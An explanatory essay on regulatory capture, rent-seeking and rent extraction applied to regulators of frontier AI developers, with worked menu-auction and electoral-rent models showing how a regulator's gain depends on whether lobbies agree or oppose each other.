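# Rent extraction by regulators of frontier AI developers when stakeholders disagree

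## Capture, rent-seeking and rent extraction

Regulators extract rent when they use their power over policy to benefit themselves. A regulator here is anyone who can impose, block or change a rule, including legislators and presidents as well as agency heads. Regulators can threaten a costly rule and collect payment for dropping it, or let rival interests pay for influence over the same decision. Economists and legal scholars developed the idea from the 1970s onward, mostly with older industries such as oil, trucking and brewing in mind. It is relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the groups that an AI rule would affect want very different rules.

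In this literature, a rent is a gain that someone obtains from power over policy, beyond what it took to get the work done. A firm earns a rent when a licensing law keeps its rivals out and lets it charge more. An official earns one when a company offers something on top of the official's salary because of a decision the official controls.

Several bodies regulate frontier AI, or could. In the United States, Congress writes federal law, agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission apply it, and the White House sets policy through executive orders. States legislate too, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public rules, counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills in state legislatures in a single year. In Europe, the European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. Safety advocates want binding limits on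 dangerous systems, while start-ups fear compliance costs that only big companies can afford. Large developers disagree with one another on issues including preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

### Capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler started from a power that only the state has, the power to coerce. An industry can use that power to get four things: cash, barriers against new rivals, measures that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and official price-fixing. Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that refiners would have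 had to split it with every new entrant.

In Stigler's account, voters tolerate regulation that benefits an industry at their expense because they vote rarely and on all issues at once. Few people will study the merits of an oil import quota that costs them a little, but refiners will because each of them gains a great deal from it. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can supply both. A representative who turns down ten large industries can expect all ten to help elect a more cooperative successor.

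That is the core of what people now call regulatory capture, which is regulation that serves the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. He did write that "as a rule" industry acquires regulation and that it operates mainly for the industry's benefit. An essay in ProMarket, the publication of Chicago's Stigler Center, treats that line as the main example of his overclaiming.

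Stigler's own evidence is more mixed than the slogan. He looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. The limits were looser where farms owned many trucks and where railways carried freight over long distances, on which trucks could hardly compete. They were also looser where the roads were good, although this effect is not statistically significant for six-wheel trucks. The first two findings fit the theory, since farmers and railways are organised interests, but a regulator who cared only about road damage would also have set looser limits where roads were good. The pattern looks more like several groups influencing the same rule than one industry controlling its regulator. Stigler conceded that his results on occupational licensing were not robust.

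*Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974) summarises the older rival, the public-interest theory, as the view that governments regulate because the public demands a remedy for inefficient or unfair markets. The two theories are easier to combine than Stigler's famous sentence suggests. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory, in which a rule can do some good for health or safety and still favour large incumbents. Drug approval requires expensive trials, which established firms can afford more easily than small ones, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of the business.

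The R Street Institute applies a similar argument to AI through the "bootlegger and Baptist" theory, named after restrictions on alcohol sales that Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from. In AI, the Baptists would be sincere safety advocates, and the bootleggers would be large developers that gain from expensive rules. That gain gives these developers a motive for capture, but it doesn't show that any particular AI rule resulted from capture. A costly safety rule may be worth its cost even if it benefits a large developer.

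### Rent-seeking

Theories of capture are about who gets the favour, while a separate literature on rent-seeking is about what people spend trying to get it. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Gordon Tullock (2003) recalls the puzzle that led him to the idea in the 1960s. Economists thought monopoly was a serious problem, yet estimates put its cost to the American economy at between 0.01 and 0.07 per cent of national product. Those estimates treated the monopolist's profit as a transfer from customers to the firm, with no loss to society as a whole.

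Tullock answered that a firm may have to buy its monopoly. Suppose that driving out its rivals would cost a firm $99 and bring it $100 in profit before that expense. The firm will spend the $99. That spending produces nothing useful, but the firm's books show a profit of only $1, so the monopoly looks almost harmless. Tullock compared this to theft. A burglar spends money on tools and a householder spends money on locks, and both expenses leave society poorer even when the burglar takes nothing. Likewise, lobbying against a political favour uses up resources just as lobbying for it does.

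Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) gave rent-seeking its name. It examines import licences in countries that ration foreign goods. Firms build factories they don't need if the state hands out licences in proportion to factory size. When officials decide case by case, firms move to the capital, travel to meet the officials, pay bribes, or hire the officials' relatives or the officials themselves when they retire.

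She put the argument in a small model. People can farm, distribute imports, or compete for import licences. They leave farming until the average earnings in distribution and licence-chasing together fall to the farm wage:

*w* = *pM* / (*D* + *R*)

Here *w* is the farm wage, *p* the distributor's margin on each unit imported, *M* the permitted quantity of imports, *D* the number of workers who distribute goods, and *R* the number who only compete for licences. Total earnings from distribution, *pM*, therefore equal *w*(*D* + *R*). Distribution needs only *D* workers, who could have earned *wD* in farming. The remainder, *wR*, is the rent. Competition for licences uses up the whole rent, because the *R* workers would have produced goods worth roughly *wR* if they had stayed in farming.

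Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds in India equalled 7.3 per cent of national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone in Turkey equalled about 15 per cent of national product in 1968. She called the Indian figures crude, and either estimate measures waste only to the extent that people competed for the licences.

A large total for lobbying spending is, on its own, weak evidence that officials gain much. A lobbyist's salary is a cost to the company, and a waste to society if the work only cancels out a rival's lobbying, but none of it goes to the official, whereas a bribe goes to the official in full. Krueger added that even bribes can lead to waste, because people will study for years and endure unemployment to get a government post that attracts bribes.

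### Rent extraction

Tullock's monopolist and Krueger's importers seek favours from government. *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), by the legal scholar Fred McChesney, examines what happens when the politician moves first. It distinguishes political rents, the profits that a government creates, from private rents, the returns that owners earn on capital they have already invested. Owners can't easily turn a factory or a brand to another use, so a politician can threaten them with a loss.

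*"Pay to Play" Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-FinanceReform* (McChesney, 2002) gives the example of Congress considering a one-dollar tax on every six-pack of beer. The tax would raise the price, cut sales and reduce the brewers' returns. The brewers will pay anything up to that loss to stop the bill. The tax revenue would go to the federal treasury, whereas the payments to prevent the tax go to the legislators' own campaign funds. If the bill dies, the legislators have gained money without changing the law.

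Suppose the tax would cost the brewers $80 million, and they pay the legislators $50 million to stop it. The legislators' net rent is what they receive minus what they lose, by their own valuation, from the policy they adopt in return. If they wanted the tax for its own sake and would have given up $30 million to get it, their net rent is $20 million. If they never wanted the tax, their net rent is the full $50 million. An insincere bill is therefore more profitable, but it is also a less credible threat. McChesney accepts in his 1987 article that a politician may sometimes have to carry out a threat at a loss so that the next one works.

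The same article observes that legislators have little reason to supervise an agency while it prepares a burdensome rule, and more reason to step in afterwards, when they can offer relief for a price. The ability to collect depends on the power to lift the threat. A statute that overturns the rule needs the president's signature, so the president can also ask for a share.

Organising makes an industry an easier target for rent extraction. A politician cannot collect 25 cents from every American in return for dropping a one-dollar tax on each of them, but a politician who threatens gun owners can deal with the National Rifle Association, which has already collected their money. McChesney did not conclude that gun owners were wrong to organise, since without the association they might have faced an actual ban.

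Competition for office limits these practices. Stigler expected voters to replace an extortionate party with one that governed at a price closer to its costs, and he expected a party with no serious rival to charge more. According to an Independent Institute review of McChesney's book *Money for Nothing*, McChesney offered his theory of extraction as a supplement to the older theories, but objected to their picture of politicians as passive brokers.

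McChesney's policy conclusion is more doubtful. He argued that payments to avoid a harmful law can leave society better off than the law would have, and he used this to oppose limits on campaign donations. The argument holds only if the threatened law is harmful; paying to stop a law that would have protected the public leaves society worse off. Extraction is also hard to distinguish from capture, as he acknowledged, because a donation to a committee chair looks the same whether the donor is buying a favour or buying off a threat. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what happened to policy and what the politician would have done without the money.

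### What a regulator can gain

Campaign money is the gain that people notice first, but there are others:

- Jobs after office. ProMarket (2021) lists employment in the "political afterlife" among the ways in which industries reward politicians. Stigler suspected that a sitting politician's law firm could serve the same purpose, since every company needs lawyers.
- Public credit. Sidak, in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, counts public accolades as a return to politicians alongside votes and contributions. A company can supply some of this by praising an official or by standing next to one at an announcement.
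- Wider powers, which include a larger staff, a bigger budget and more discretion over whom to investigate.
- Revenue or shares for the treasury.

A gain to the treasury differs from the rest because the official can't keep it personally. An official who bargains hard on behalf of taxpayers may just be doing the job. Stigler noted that a tariff on oil would have given the treasury the profits that the quota gave refiners, and few people would call that revenue a rent for the minister who collected it. Still, officials can benefit from public money by claiming credit for it or deciding how to spend it. McChesney's example is American police departments that keep the assets they seize in drug cases, which enlarges the budgets their chiefs control. Government shares in AI companies would raise the same issue, and could also give the government influence over how the companies behave.

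Lobbying officials is not corrupt in itself. Votes count equally however much each voter has at stake, and Stigler saw persuasion and paid representatives as ways for the people most affected to have more influence. Officials who write rules for complicated AI systems also need information that developers hold. An official who hears six delegations, takes nothing from them and decides on the merits has earned no rent. But "rent" is an economic term that doesn't imply a crime, so even a lawful donation is a rent if the donor gives it because the recipient has power over a rule.

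### Horizontal and vertical conflict

Galiani, Long and colleagues (2016), in *Horizontal and Vertical Conflict*, distinguish two kinds of political conflict, both of which occur in capture, rent-seeking and rent extraction. Horizontal conflict is disagreement among constituencies about which policy to adopt, while vertical conflict is between those who govern and the governed over the gains of office.

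Suppose a law required every developer to submit its models for testing before release. Safety advocates might welcome it, a start-up might not survive the cost, and a large developer might accept it on condition that the same law overrode stricter state laws. This conflict among stakeholders is horizontal. The conflict would be vertical if the official who approves releases held one back until the developer hired the official's former colleague. Although the advocates and the developers disagree about the test, both have an interest in an official who doesn't trade approvals for favors.

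If more horizontal conflict produces more vertical conflict, an AI regulator would collect more when developers, start-ups and safety advocates disagree more. Inequality is a common proxy for horizontal conflict, and Galiani and colleagues show that, across 91 countries, more unequal societies tend to be more corrupt. They explain that this correlation can't settle the question, because corruption may cause inequality by falling hardest on the poor or, more likely in their view, good institutions may reduce both.

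Disagreement among stakeholders could increase rent extraction in two ways. Lobbies that want opposite things have more to lose from each other's success, so they have more reason to pay the official who decides between them. Voters who care intensely about policy may also tolerate a candidate who enriches himself, as long as he supports the policies they want. Neither effect is guaranteed, since a lobby that expects to be outbid may offer nothing.

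## What several lobbies pay one regulator

Common agency is a situation in which several parties (principals), such as lobbies, try to influence one decision-maker (the agent), such as a regulator. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, built the model of it that many later theories of lobbying use. Their examples include regular diners who tip a waiter for good service and industries that offer a regulator a lucrative position on retirement. In this model, how much each lobby pays depends heavily on whether the lobbies want the same thing.

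### How the bidding works

The game has three steps:

1. Each lobby offers the regulator a contribution schedule, which is a promise of how much it will pay for each policy that the regulator might choose. The lobbies make their offers at the same time and don't coordinate them.
2. For every available policy, the regulator adds up the payments it would bring and subtracts what the policy costs by the regulator's own lights. The regulator then chooses the policy with the best balance.
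3. Each lobby pays the amount it promised for that policy.

A developer might offer $5 million for a light testing rule, $2 million for a moderate one and nothing for a strict one. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997) observe in *Common Agency and Coordination* that such offers may be bribes but are more typically implicit, and therefore legal, promises of campaign support.

This regulator takes the best deal on offer and makes no threats, unlike McChesney's legislators. A lobby pays because it knows what the regulator would otherwise do in return for the other lobbies' money.

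An equilibrium is a set of offers that no lobby could improve on by changing its own while the others keep theirs. The game has many equilibria. Bernheim and Whinston concentrate on the truthful equilibrium, in which each lobby's offers differ between policies by exactly what the difference is worth to it. The developer's offers above are truthful if a light rule is worth $3 million more to it than a moderate one. In symbols, a truthful lobby offers

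*f*(*x*) = max(0, *g*(*x*) − *n*)

for policy *x*, where *g*(*x*) is what the policy is worth to the lobby and *n* is the gain it insists on keeping. The lobby only has to decide on *n*. "Truthful" is a slightly misleading name, because a lobby to which a light rule is worth $50 million may still offer only $5 million for it, as long as the differences between its offers are right.

There are two reasons to expect truthful offers. First, whatever the other lobbies do, at least one of a lobby's best replies is truthful, so a lobby loses nothing by making only truthful offers. Second, Bernheim and Whinston show that if the lobbies can talk to each other, truthful outcomes are the only ones that no group of lobbies could upset with a deal its own members would keep. Neither reason proves that real people bid this way, which laboratory experiments would have to test.

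Truthful offers reflect each lobby's gains and losses at full value, so the regulator chooses the policy that is best for the regulator and the lobbies taken together. Economists call that policy efficient, but it may be efficient only for those participants. Dixit and colleagues point out that people who don't lobby can lose from it if the regulator gives no weight to their welfare.

Each lobby wants to pay as little as it can, but it must leave the regulator no worse off than if the regulator ignored it and struck the best deal with everyone else. In equilibrium, the regulator is therefore exactly as well off as if any one lobby paid nothing while the others kept to their payment schedules. With truthful offers, this usually means that each lobby pays an amount equal to the combined loss its presence causes the regulator and the other lobbies.

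Bernheim and Whinston illustrate their model with the sale of an object that comes in two pieces. Bidder A values the first piece at 6, the second at 5 and the whole at 8. Bidder B values the first piece at 5, the second at 6 and the whole at 7. The best division gives A the first piece and B the second, for a total of 12. Without A, B would have had the whole object, worth 7, instead of a piece worth 6, so A pays 1. Without B, A would have had 8 instead of 6, so B pays 2. The seller collects 3, although some equilibria that aren't truthful would bring in as much as 7.

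Now suppose B valued the whole object at 9. The best division would stay the same and B would still pay 2, but A would pay 3 instead of 1. If lobbies behave like these bidders, then when one camp starts to care more about getting its favourite AI rules, its opponents pay the regulator more.

### Allies and opponents

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any of these papers. A regulator chooses the strictness *x* of a rule and thinks *m* = 10 is right. Any other choice costs the regulator (*x* − 10)², measured in money. A strict lobby wants 16 and a lenient lobby wants 4, so each lobby's ideal is *d* = 6 away from the regulator's. Each lobby loses the squared distance between the rule and its ideal. If nobody lobbies, the regulator chooses 10 and each lobby loses 36.

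With only one strict lobby, the policy that minimises the combined loss, (*x* − 10)² + (*x* − 16)², is 13. At 13 the regulator loses 3² = 9, and the lobby's loss falls by 27, from 36 to 9. The regulator could have refused the offer, stayed at 10 and lost nothing, so the lobby has to pay 9 and has no reason to pay more. The regulator's net rent is therefore zero, while the lobby is 27 − 9 = 18 better off. This split assumes that the lobby can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Dixit and colleagues note that if the two sides bargained instead, they would share the gain.

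Next, add a second lobby that also wants 16. The combined loss is now (*x* − 10)² + 2(*x* − 16)², which is smallest at 14. The regulator loses 4² = 16 and each lobby loses 4. To find what each lobby pays, compare this with the policy of 13 that the regulator would choose if one of them were absent:

- Without the second lobby, the regulator loses 9 and the first lobby loses 9, which makes 18.
- With the second lobby, the regulator loses 16 and the first lobby loses 4, which makes 20.

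The second lobby's presence therefore costs the others 2, and by symmetry so does the first's. But if each lobby paid only 2, the regulator would collect 4 for a policy that costs it 16, so it would do better to refuse both offers and go back to 10. The usual payment rule fails here because it sets each lobby's payment on the assumption that its ally still pays, which leaves each lobby relying on the other to compensate the regulator.

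Because the regulator can refuse every offer, the allies must pay 16 between them. The theory doesn't determine how they divide this. They might pay 8 each, or one might pay 2 and the other 14. Either way, the regulator receives 16 and loses 16, so its net rent is still zero.

Now suppose that the second lobby is lenient and wants 4. The combined loss, (*x* − 10)² + (*x* − 16)² + (*x* − 4)², is smallest at 10, so the two lobbies cancel out and the rule stays where the regulator wanted it. Each lobby still pays:

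- Without the strict lobby, the regulator would choose 7. It would lose 9 and the lenient lobby would lose 9, which makes 18.
- With the strict lobby, the regulator loses nothing and the lenient lobby loses 36.

The strict lobby's presence therefore leaves the others 36 − 18 = 18 worse off, and the lobby pays 18. By the same calculation, the lenient lobby pays 18. The regulator collects 36 for the policy it would have chosen anyway, so its net rent is 36.

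Each lobby pays for a rule of 10, which the regulator already prefers, to keep the regulator from siding with the other lobby. The strict lobby's truthful offer is 54 − (*x* − 16)² wherever that is positive, or 45 for a rule of 13, 18 for a rule of 10 and nothing for a rule of 7. The lenient lobby's offer is the mirror image. A rule of 10 therefore brings the regulator 36, 18 from each lobby. If it chose 13, it would collect 45 from the strict lobby and lose 9 on the policy, which also leaves 36, and a rule of 7 would leave it the same amount from the lenient lobby. If either lobby cut its payment for 10 even slightly, the regulator would do better by taking the other lobby's side.

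A lobby that wants to keep the rule where it is can also bring the regulator a rent. Suppose the strict lobby faces a second lobby whose ideal is 10, the same as the regulator's. The rule moves to 12. The strict lobby pays 8, the second lobby pays 2 to stop the rule from moving further, and the regulator loses 4, so its net rent is 6.

| Lobbies | Policy | Total paid | Regulator's loss from the policy | Net rent |
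|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One strict lobby | 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Two strict lobbies | 14 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| One strict lobby, one defender of the status quo | 12 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| One strict lobby, one lenient lobby | 10 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

When the lobbies agree, the policy moves towards what they want, and the regulator is no better off than if nobody had lobbied. This is capture, at least if the regulator was right that 10 served the public best. When the lobbies oppose each other, the policy doesn't move and the regulator gains, which is extraction. An observer who saw only the policy would find nothing wrong in the case where the regulator profits most, while one who saw only the payments might wrongly conclude that the regulator gained from the 16 that the allied lobbies paid it.

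The net rent from opposed lobbies also grows quickly with the distance between them. In this example it equals *d*², so doubling each lobby's distance from the regulator would raise the rent from 36 to 144. Allies can avoid paying a rent without agreeing on everything. If the strict lobby's ally wanted 13 instead of 16, the regulator would still earn nothing, because both lobbies would pull it in the same direction strongly enough.

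Opposed lobbies would be better off if both stopped lobbying. Each loses 36 from the policy and pays 18, a total of 54. If neither lobbied, the policy would be the same and each would lose only the 36. But neither can safely stop alone, since the other would then pull the policy three steps further away and leave it with a loss of 81. Each would also be tempted to break a truce, because a lobby that did so would lose 9 from the policy and pay 9, a total of 18 instead of 36.

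A binding agreement between the lobbies would solve this. Lefebvre and Martimort (2023), in *Reform for Sale*, point out that in the standard model joining forces doesn't change the policy, so lobbies gain from it only if it reduces what the regulator can extract. If the strict and lenient lobbies negotiated with the regulator as one, the rule would stay at 10 and the lobbies would pay 36 less in total. A regulator who profits from the dispute therefore has a reason to discourage a settlement.

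### When the regulator earns a rent

The example follows a more general pattern. Let *V*(*A*) be the most that the regulator and lobby *A* could gain together if they dealt only with each other, compared with the regulator's favourite policy and no payments. Define *V*(*B*) in the same way for lobby *B*, and let *V*(*A*, *B*) be the most that all three could gain together. A lobby can keep at most what it adds to the total, so *A* can keep *V*(*A*, *B*) − *V*(*B*) and *B* can keep *V*(*A*, *B*) − *V*(*A*). The regulator gets what is left over:

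net rent = *V*(*A*) + *V*(*B*) − *V*(*A*, *B*)

If this is negative, the regulator refuses to take a loss and its net rent is zero.

The regulator earns a rent when the gains it could make with each lobby separately add up to more than the gain they can all make together. In the example, each lobby alone could create a gain of 18 with the regulator. Two opposed lobbies create no joint gain, because the best policy for everyone is the one the regulator would have chosen anyway, so the net rent is 18 + 18 − 0 = 36. Two allied lobbies create a joint gain of 48, which is more than 36, so the net rent is zero.

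This condition for two lobbies follows from Bernheim and Whinston's results. Laussel and Le Breton (2001), in *Conflict and cooperation*, developed a general theory of the payoffs in such games, especially the agent's. They assumed that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, so any rent comes from competition among the principals and not from the agent's private information. Billette de Villemeur and Versaevel (2003), in *From private to public common agency*, extended two of their propositions to cases where a principal's payoff depends on more than what that principal receives. Most regulation fits this description because one rule applies to everybody.

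With three or more lobbies, allies and opponents can be present at once. Bernheim and Whinston give an example with three bidders and three possible actions:

| Action | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The first action is best overall, with a total value of 30. Without C, the decision-maker would choose the second action, which gives A and B 29 between them instead of 20, so C pays 9. Removing only A or only B would not change the decision, so neither one's presence alone makes anyone else worse off. Without both, the decision-maker would choose the third action, which gives C 13 instead of 10, so A and B must pay 3 between them. The decision-maker collects 12, three-quarters of it from C, the isolated bidder.

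The regulator does best when lobbies compete over shares of a fixed amount. Dixit and colleagues study a government that can give money to some groups and tax others. If one lobby stops contributing, the government cuts that lobby's transfer by the missing amount and gives the money to other lobbies, which return all of it through their truthful offers. The government loses nothing, so no single lobby has any power over it.

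A single lobby dealing with such a government would keep the entire gain from the relationship, but if there is a second lobby, the government captures all of it. Each lobby is then as badly off as if it alone had stopped lobbying, and worse off than if none had lobbied. Dixit and colleagues describe this as a prisoners' dilemma.

The result depends on the government being able to transfer money without waste. If it can help a group only through tariffs or production subsidies, it has to distort the economy further to replace a lost contributor. The government dislikes doing this, which gives each lobby some power. Dixit and colleagues suggest that organised interests might therefore support a constitutional rule that restricts the government to inefficient ways of helping them. By the same reasoning, officials can probably extract more when they divide a subsidy or a contract among rivals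 than when they set one technical standard for all of them.

### Lobbies of unequal strength

The best-known application of the model is Grossman and Helpman's *Protection For Sale* (1992; journal version 1994), in which industries bid for tariffs with campaign contributions. The government values a dollar of contributions at 1 and a dollar of voters' welfare at *a*. A truthful lobby offers one more dollar for each extra dollar that a tariff brings its members. The government therefore acts as if a dollar is worth 1 + *a* when it goes to a member of an organised industry and *a* when it goes to anyone else.

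Organised groups count twice as much as everyone else if *a* is 1, but only 10 per cent more if *a* is 10. Economists have tried to estimate *a* from data on tariffs. Whatever its value, consumers without a lobby get some protection, but only as much as the government's own concern for them provides.

Lobbies may also differ in how cheaply they can reward an official. A company with a famous name might provide publicity at almost no cost, while a small advocacy group has to raise every dollar it gives. Bernheim and Whinston show that the official then weights each lobby's interests by the value of its rewards per dollar spent.

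Suppose each dollar the strict lobby spends is worth two to the regulator, and the rest of the earlier example is unchanged. The rule moves from 10 to 11.5, and the regulator's net rent rises from 36 to 57. The lenient lobby pays slightly more than before and gets a worse policy. Capture and extraction can therefore occur together, and the result that lobbying leaves the policy unchanged holds only when the opposing sides are evenly matched.

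### Promises, secrets and missing lobbies

The model assumes that everyone keeps their promises. *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Stole, 2024) describes the payment schedules in the standard game as enforceable, but no court will enforce a promise to fund a campaign in return for a favourable rule. A lobby could refuse to pay once the rule is in force, and an official could take the money and then reconsider the rule. Bernheim and Whinston's diners keep their promises because they want good service on their next visit. Such promises are probably most reliable between lobbies and officials who expect to deal with each other for years. They are less reliable when an official is about to leave, although a company that hopes to influence the official's successors still has some reason to honour a job offer.

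The lobbies in the basic model also know what the regulator wants, so they know the least they can offer. Martimort and Stole consider a legislator who divides a fixed budget between two opposed groups and whose bias towards one of them is private. A group that offers enough to win over a hostile legislator will overpay a friendly one. To avoid this, each group makes less effort to influence legislators who lean the other way. This weakens competition between the groups and lowers the legislator's payoff, which is surprising because private information usually helps an agent get better terms. The result suggests that the net rent of 36 in the example is too high for a regulator whose views the lobbies have to guess.

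Private information can also change which policies lobbies pay for. In one of Martimort and Stole's equilibria, two opposed lobbies pay nothing for a range of policies in the middle, so politicians choose better-paid positions on either side. Opposition between lobbies therefore may not keep the policy near the regulator's own ideal.

Another assumption is that the official can deliver whatever policy the lobbies pay for, but many officials can only make it more likely. Lefebvre and Martimort model an official whose hidden effort raises the chance that a reform passes, so the lobbies can base payment on whether it passes but not on the effort. The basic results would still hold if a lobby could also demand money from the official whenever the outcome hurt it, but Lefebvre and Martimort consider this unrealistic because an official would refuse to pay. Without such payments, the lobbies have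 to leave the official a rent to get any effort, even when nobody opposes the reform.

Suppose a bill is worth 80 to a lobby, and giving it a probability *p* of passing costs the official 50*p*² in effort. The lobby does best by promising to pay 40 if the bill passes. The official then chooses *p* = 0.4, because further effort would cost more than it adds to the expected payment. The expected payment is 0.4 × 40 = 16 and the effort costs 8, which leaves the official a rent of 8. The official can therefore earn a rent even when the lobbies agree, unlike in the simpler example.

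Hidden effort also leads allied lobbies to free-ride on each other. Suppose that two lobbies each value the same bill at 40, instead of one lobby valuing it at 80. A lobby that raises its promise bears the full cost of the increase but gets only half the benefit, so each promises about 13, and the bill's chance of passing falls from 40 per cent to about 27 per cent. If one lobby valued the bill at 70 and the other at 10, the smaller one would pay nothing. In Lefebvre and Martimort's model, too, a group stays out when its stake is too small to justify the cost of motivating the official.

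The most important assumption for AI policy may be that every interest has a lobby. Dixit and colleagues take the list of lobbies as given and note that some groups can persuade their members to contribute while others can't. Grossman and Helpman discuss the formation of lobbies only as a possible extension. The strictness example has a different outcome if the people who want a strict rule have no organisation. The lenient lobby then moves the rule from 10 to 7 and pays the regulator just enough to cover the regulator's loss.

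If the strict side also organised, the rule would return to 10, but the regulator would collect 36. The strict side would lose 36 from the policy and pay the regulator 18, a total of 54, instead of losing 81. It should therefore organise if doing so costs less than 27. A group with many scattered members might well face a higher cost. Lefebvre and Martimort also find that when opposed groups compete directly, the weaker one is more likely to stay out. So even when the public is divided, the regulator may receive an offer from only one side, and the outcome will then look more like capture than extraction.

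## What politicians can keep when voters disagree

Politicians depend on voters as well as on lobbies. An electoral rent is what a winning candidate can keep without losing the election. It should be zero when two candidates compete freely.

Suppose two candidates promise the same public services, and voters have no reason besides taxes to prefer either of them. The first candidate plans to set taxes $1,000 per citizen above the cost of the services and keep the difference. The second can win every vote by offering the same services and keeping $999. The first can then win the votes back by keeping $998, and the undercutting stops only when neither keeps anything. Some voters may want more services than others, but the candidates still can't keep any money, because everyone prefers a lower tax for the same services.

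The argument assumes that at least two candidates are running. In *Complete Loss of Competition*, Notsu, Semma and Harada (2026) studied elections in which the winner ran unopposed. They found that politicians' salaries responded to the lack of a rival, most strongly after the first uncontested win, and concluded that unopposed politicians are more likely to seek personal gain.

A second candidate may not be enough, however. In *Electoral competition and political rents* (Polo, 1998), voters know exactly what each candidate would keep, but the candidates don't know how the electorate as a whole will lean. A candidate who keeps a dollar less than his rival is then only slightly more likely to win, so he has much less reason to undercut. The uncertainty has to be about the whole electorate, because uncertainty about individual voters would mostly cancel out in a large country.

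### Polo's formula

Galiani and colleagues set out a version of the model with *I* citizens, who differ only in income. Each candidate proposes a tax rate τ and an amount *g* of a public good per citizen. If mean income is *y*, the tax raises τ*y* per citizen, and the winner keeps whatever the public good doesn't use up:

*r* = *I*(τ*y* − *g*)

A citizen with income *y*ᵢ values a candidate's platform at (1 − τ)*y*ᵢ + *H*(*g*), where *H* is the benefit of the public good, which grows more slowly as *g* rises. The citizen also values the candidate's personal appeal, such as competence. The candidates don't know whose appeal will be greater, only the probability distribution *F* of the difference. If their platforms are identical, each has an even chance of winning. The slope of *F* at that point, *F*′(0), measures how much a slightly better platform raises a candidate's chance. The harder the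 election is to predict, the smaller *F*′(0) is.

Richer voters lose more from a higher tax rate, so voters' opinions of any two platforms line up by income. Whoever wins over the voter with the median income, *y*ₘ, therefore wins the election. In equilibrium both candidates offer the same platform, with the amount of public good that the median voter wants, and the winner's rent is

*r* = *I*·*y* / (2·*y*ₘ·*F*′(0))

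Suppose a candidate raises the tax rate by a small amount *t* and plans to keep the proceeds. The rent grows by *I*·*y*·*t*, and he has a one-half chance of collecting it, so his expected gain is ½·*I*·*y*·*t*. But the median voter now pays *y*ₘ·*t* more, which lowers the candidate's chance of winning by *F*′(0)·*y*ₘ·*t*. Since he already planned to keep a rent of *r*, his expected loss is *r*·*F*′(0)·*y*ₘ·*t*. He stops raising the tax when the expected gain equals the expected loss, and solving for *r* gives the formula.

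In an invented example, everyone earns $60,000, and a platform worth $100 more to the median voter raises a candidate's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. *F*′(0) is therefore 0.0005 per dollar. Each candidate plans to keep $1,000 per citizen and, with an even chance of winning, expects $500. If one candidate cut the amount to $900, his chance of winning would rise to 55 per cent, but 55 per cent of $900 is only $495. If he raised it to $1,100, his chance would fall to 45 per cent, and he would also expect $495.

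If the median income falls to $40,000 while the mean stays at $60,000, the ratio of mean to median income rises from 1 to 1.5, and the rent rises by half, to $1,500 per citizen. The median voter still contributes $1,000, which is now 2.5 per cent of that voter's income, but the same rate on the mean income raises $1,500. In effect, the candidates can take only a limited amount from the median voter, so they can collect more rent in total when that voter pays a smaller share of the tax.

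So the result depends on who pays for the rent, and only indirectly on how much voters disagree. Three voters who earn $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000 disagree about taxes far more than three who earn $60,000 each, but the median income equals the mean in both groups, so the formula gives the same rent. With incomes of $10,000, $70,000 and $100,000, the median is above the mean, and the rent falls to about $857 per citizen even though incomes are very unequal. In most countries the median is below the mean, which is why people summarise the model as a link between inequality and rents. If AI developers paid the rent, the result would depend on how much of the cost reached the median voter.

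Rents rise as the election becomes harder to predict. If the difference in appeal follows a normal distribution, the rent is proportional to its standard deviation. Disagreement among voters could therefore also raise rents by making elections less predictable, but the model takes *F*, and so the uncertainty, as given. Galiani and colleagues tested both effects in a laboratory and found support only for the effect of inequality.

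Candidates who enjoy winning for its own sake keep less rent. If holding office were worth $400 per citizen to each candidate in the example, the rent would fall from $1,000 to $600. The electoral system may matter too. Persson and Tabellini (1998) argue in *The size and scope of government* that majoritarian elections leave politicians with smaller rents than proportional ones do, because they focus competition on a few marginal districts. Their model also predicts fewer public goods and a larger government under the majoritarian system, so voters are not necessarily better off.

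### Playing groups against each other

In Polo's model, candidates offer everyone the same tax rate and public good. An incumbent who can favour some groups over others has more ways to escape voters' control.

Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, studied voters who judge politicians by results and remove those who fall short. Even united voters have to let a politician keep something. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, explains that they give him just enough rent for the threat of losing office to keep him from behaving too badly. Suppose an incumbent controls a budget of 90 each term and values a dollar next term at 80 cents today. He could take all 90 now and lose office. But if voters let him keep 18 every term, staying in office is worth 18 / (1 − 0.8) = 90 to him, so he gains nothing by taking it all. United voters can therefore insist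 that he spend the other 72 on them each term.

If the voters are instead divided into three districts that each care only about their own share, and the incumbent needs two of them to win, the districts will undercut each other. If each demands 24, he can pay two and give the third nothing. The third will then offer its support for 23, one of the others will drop to 22, and so on until he can win re-election for almost nothing. Padro i Miquel (2006) describes this in *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* as citizens bidding away all the rents in their competition to join the winning coalition.

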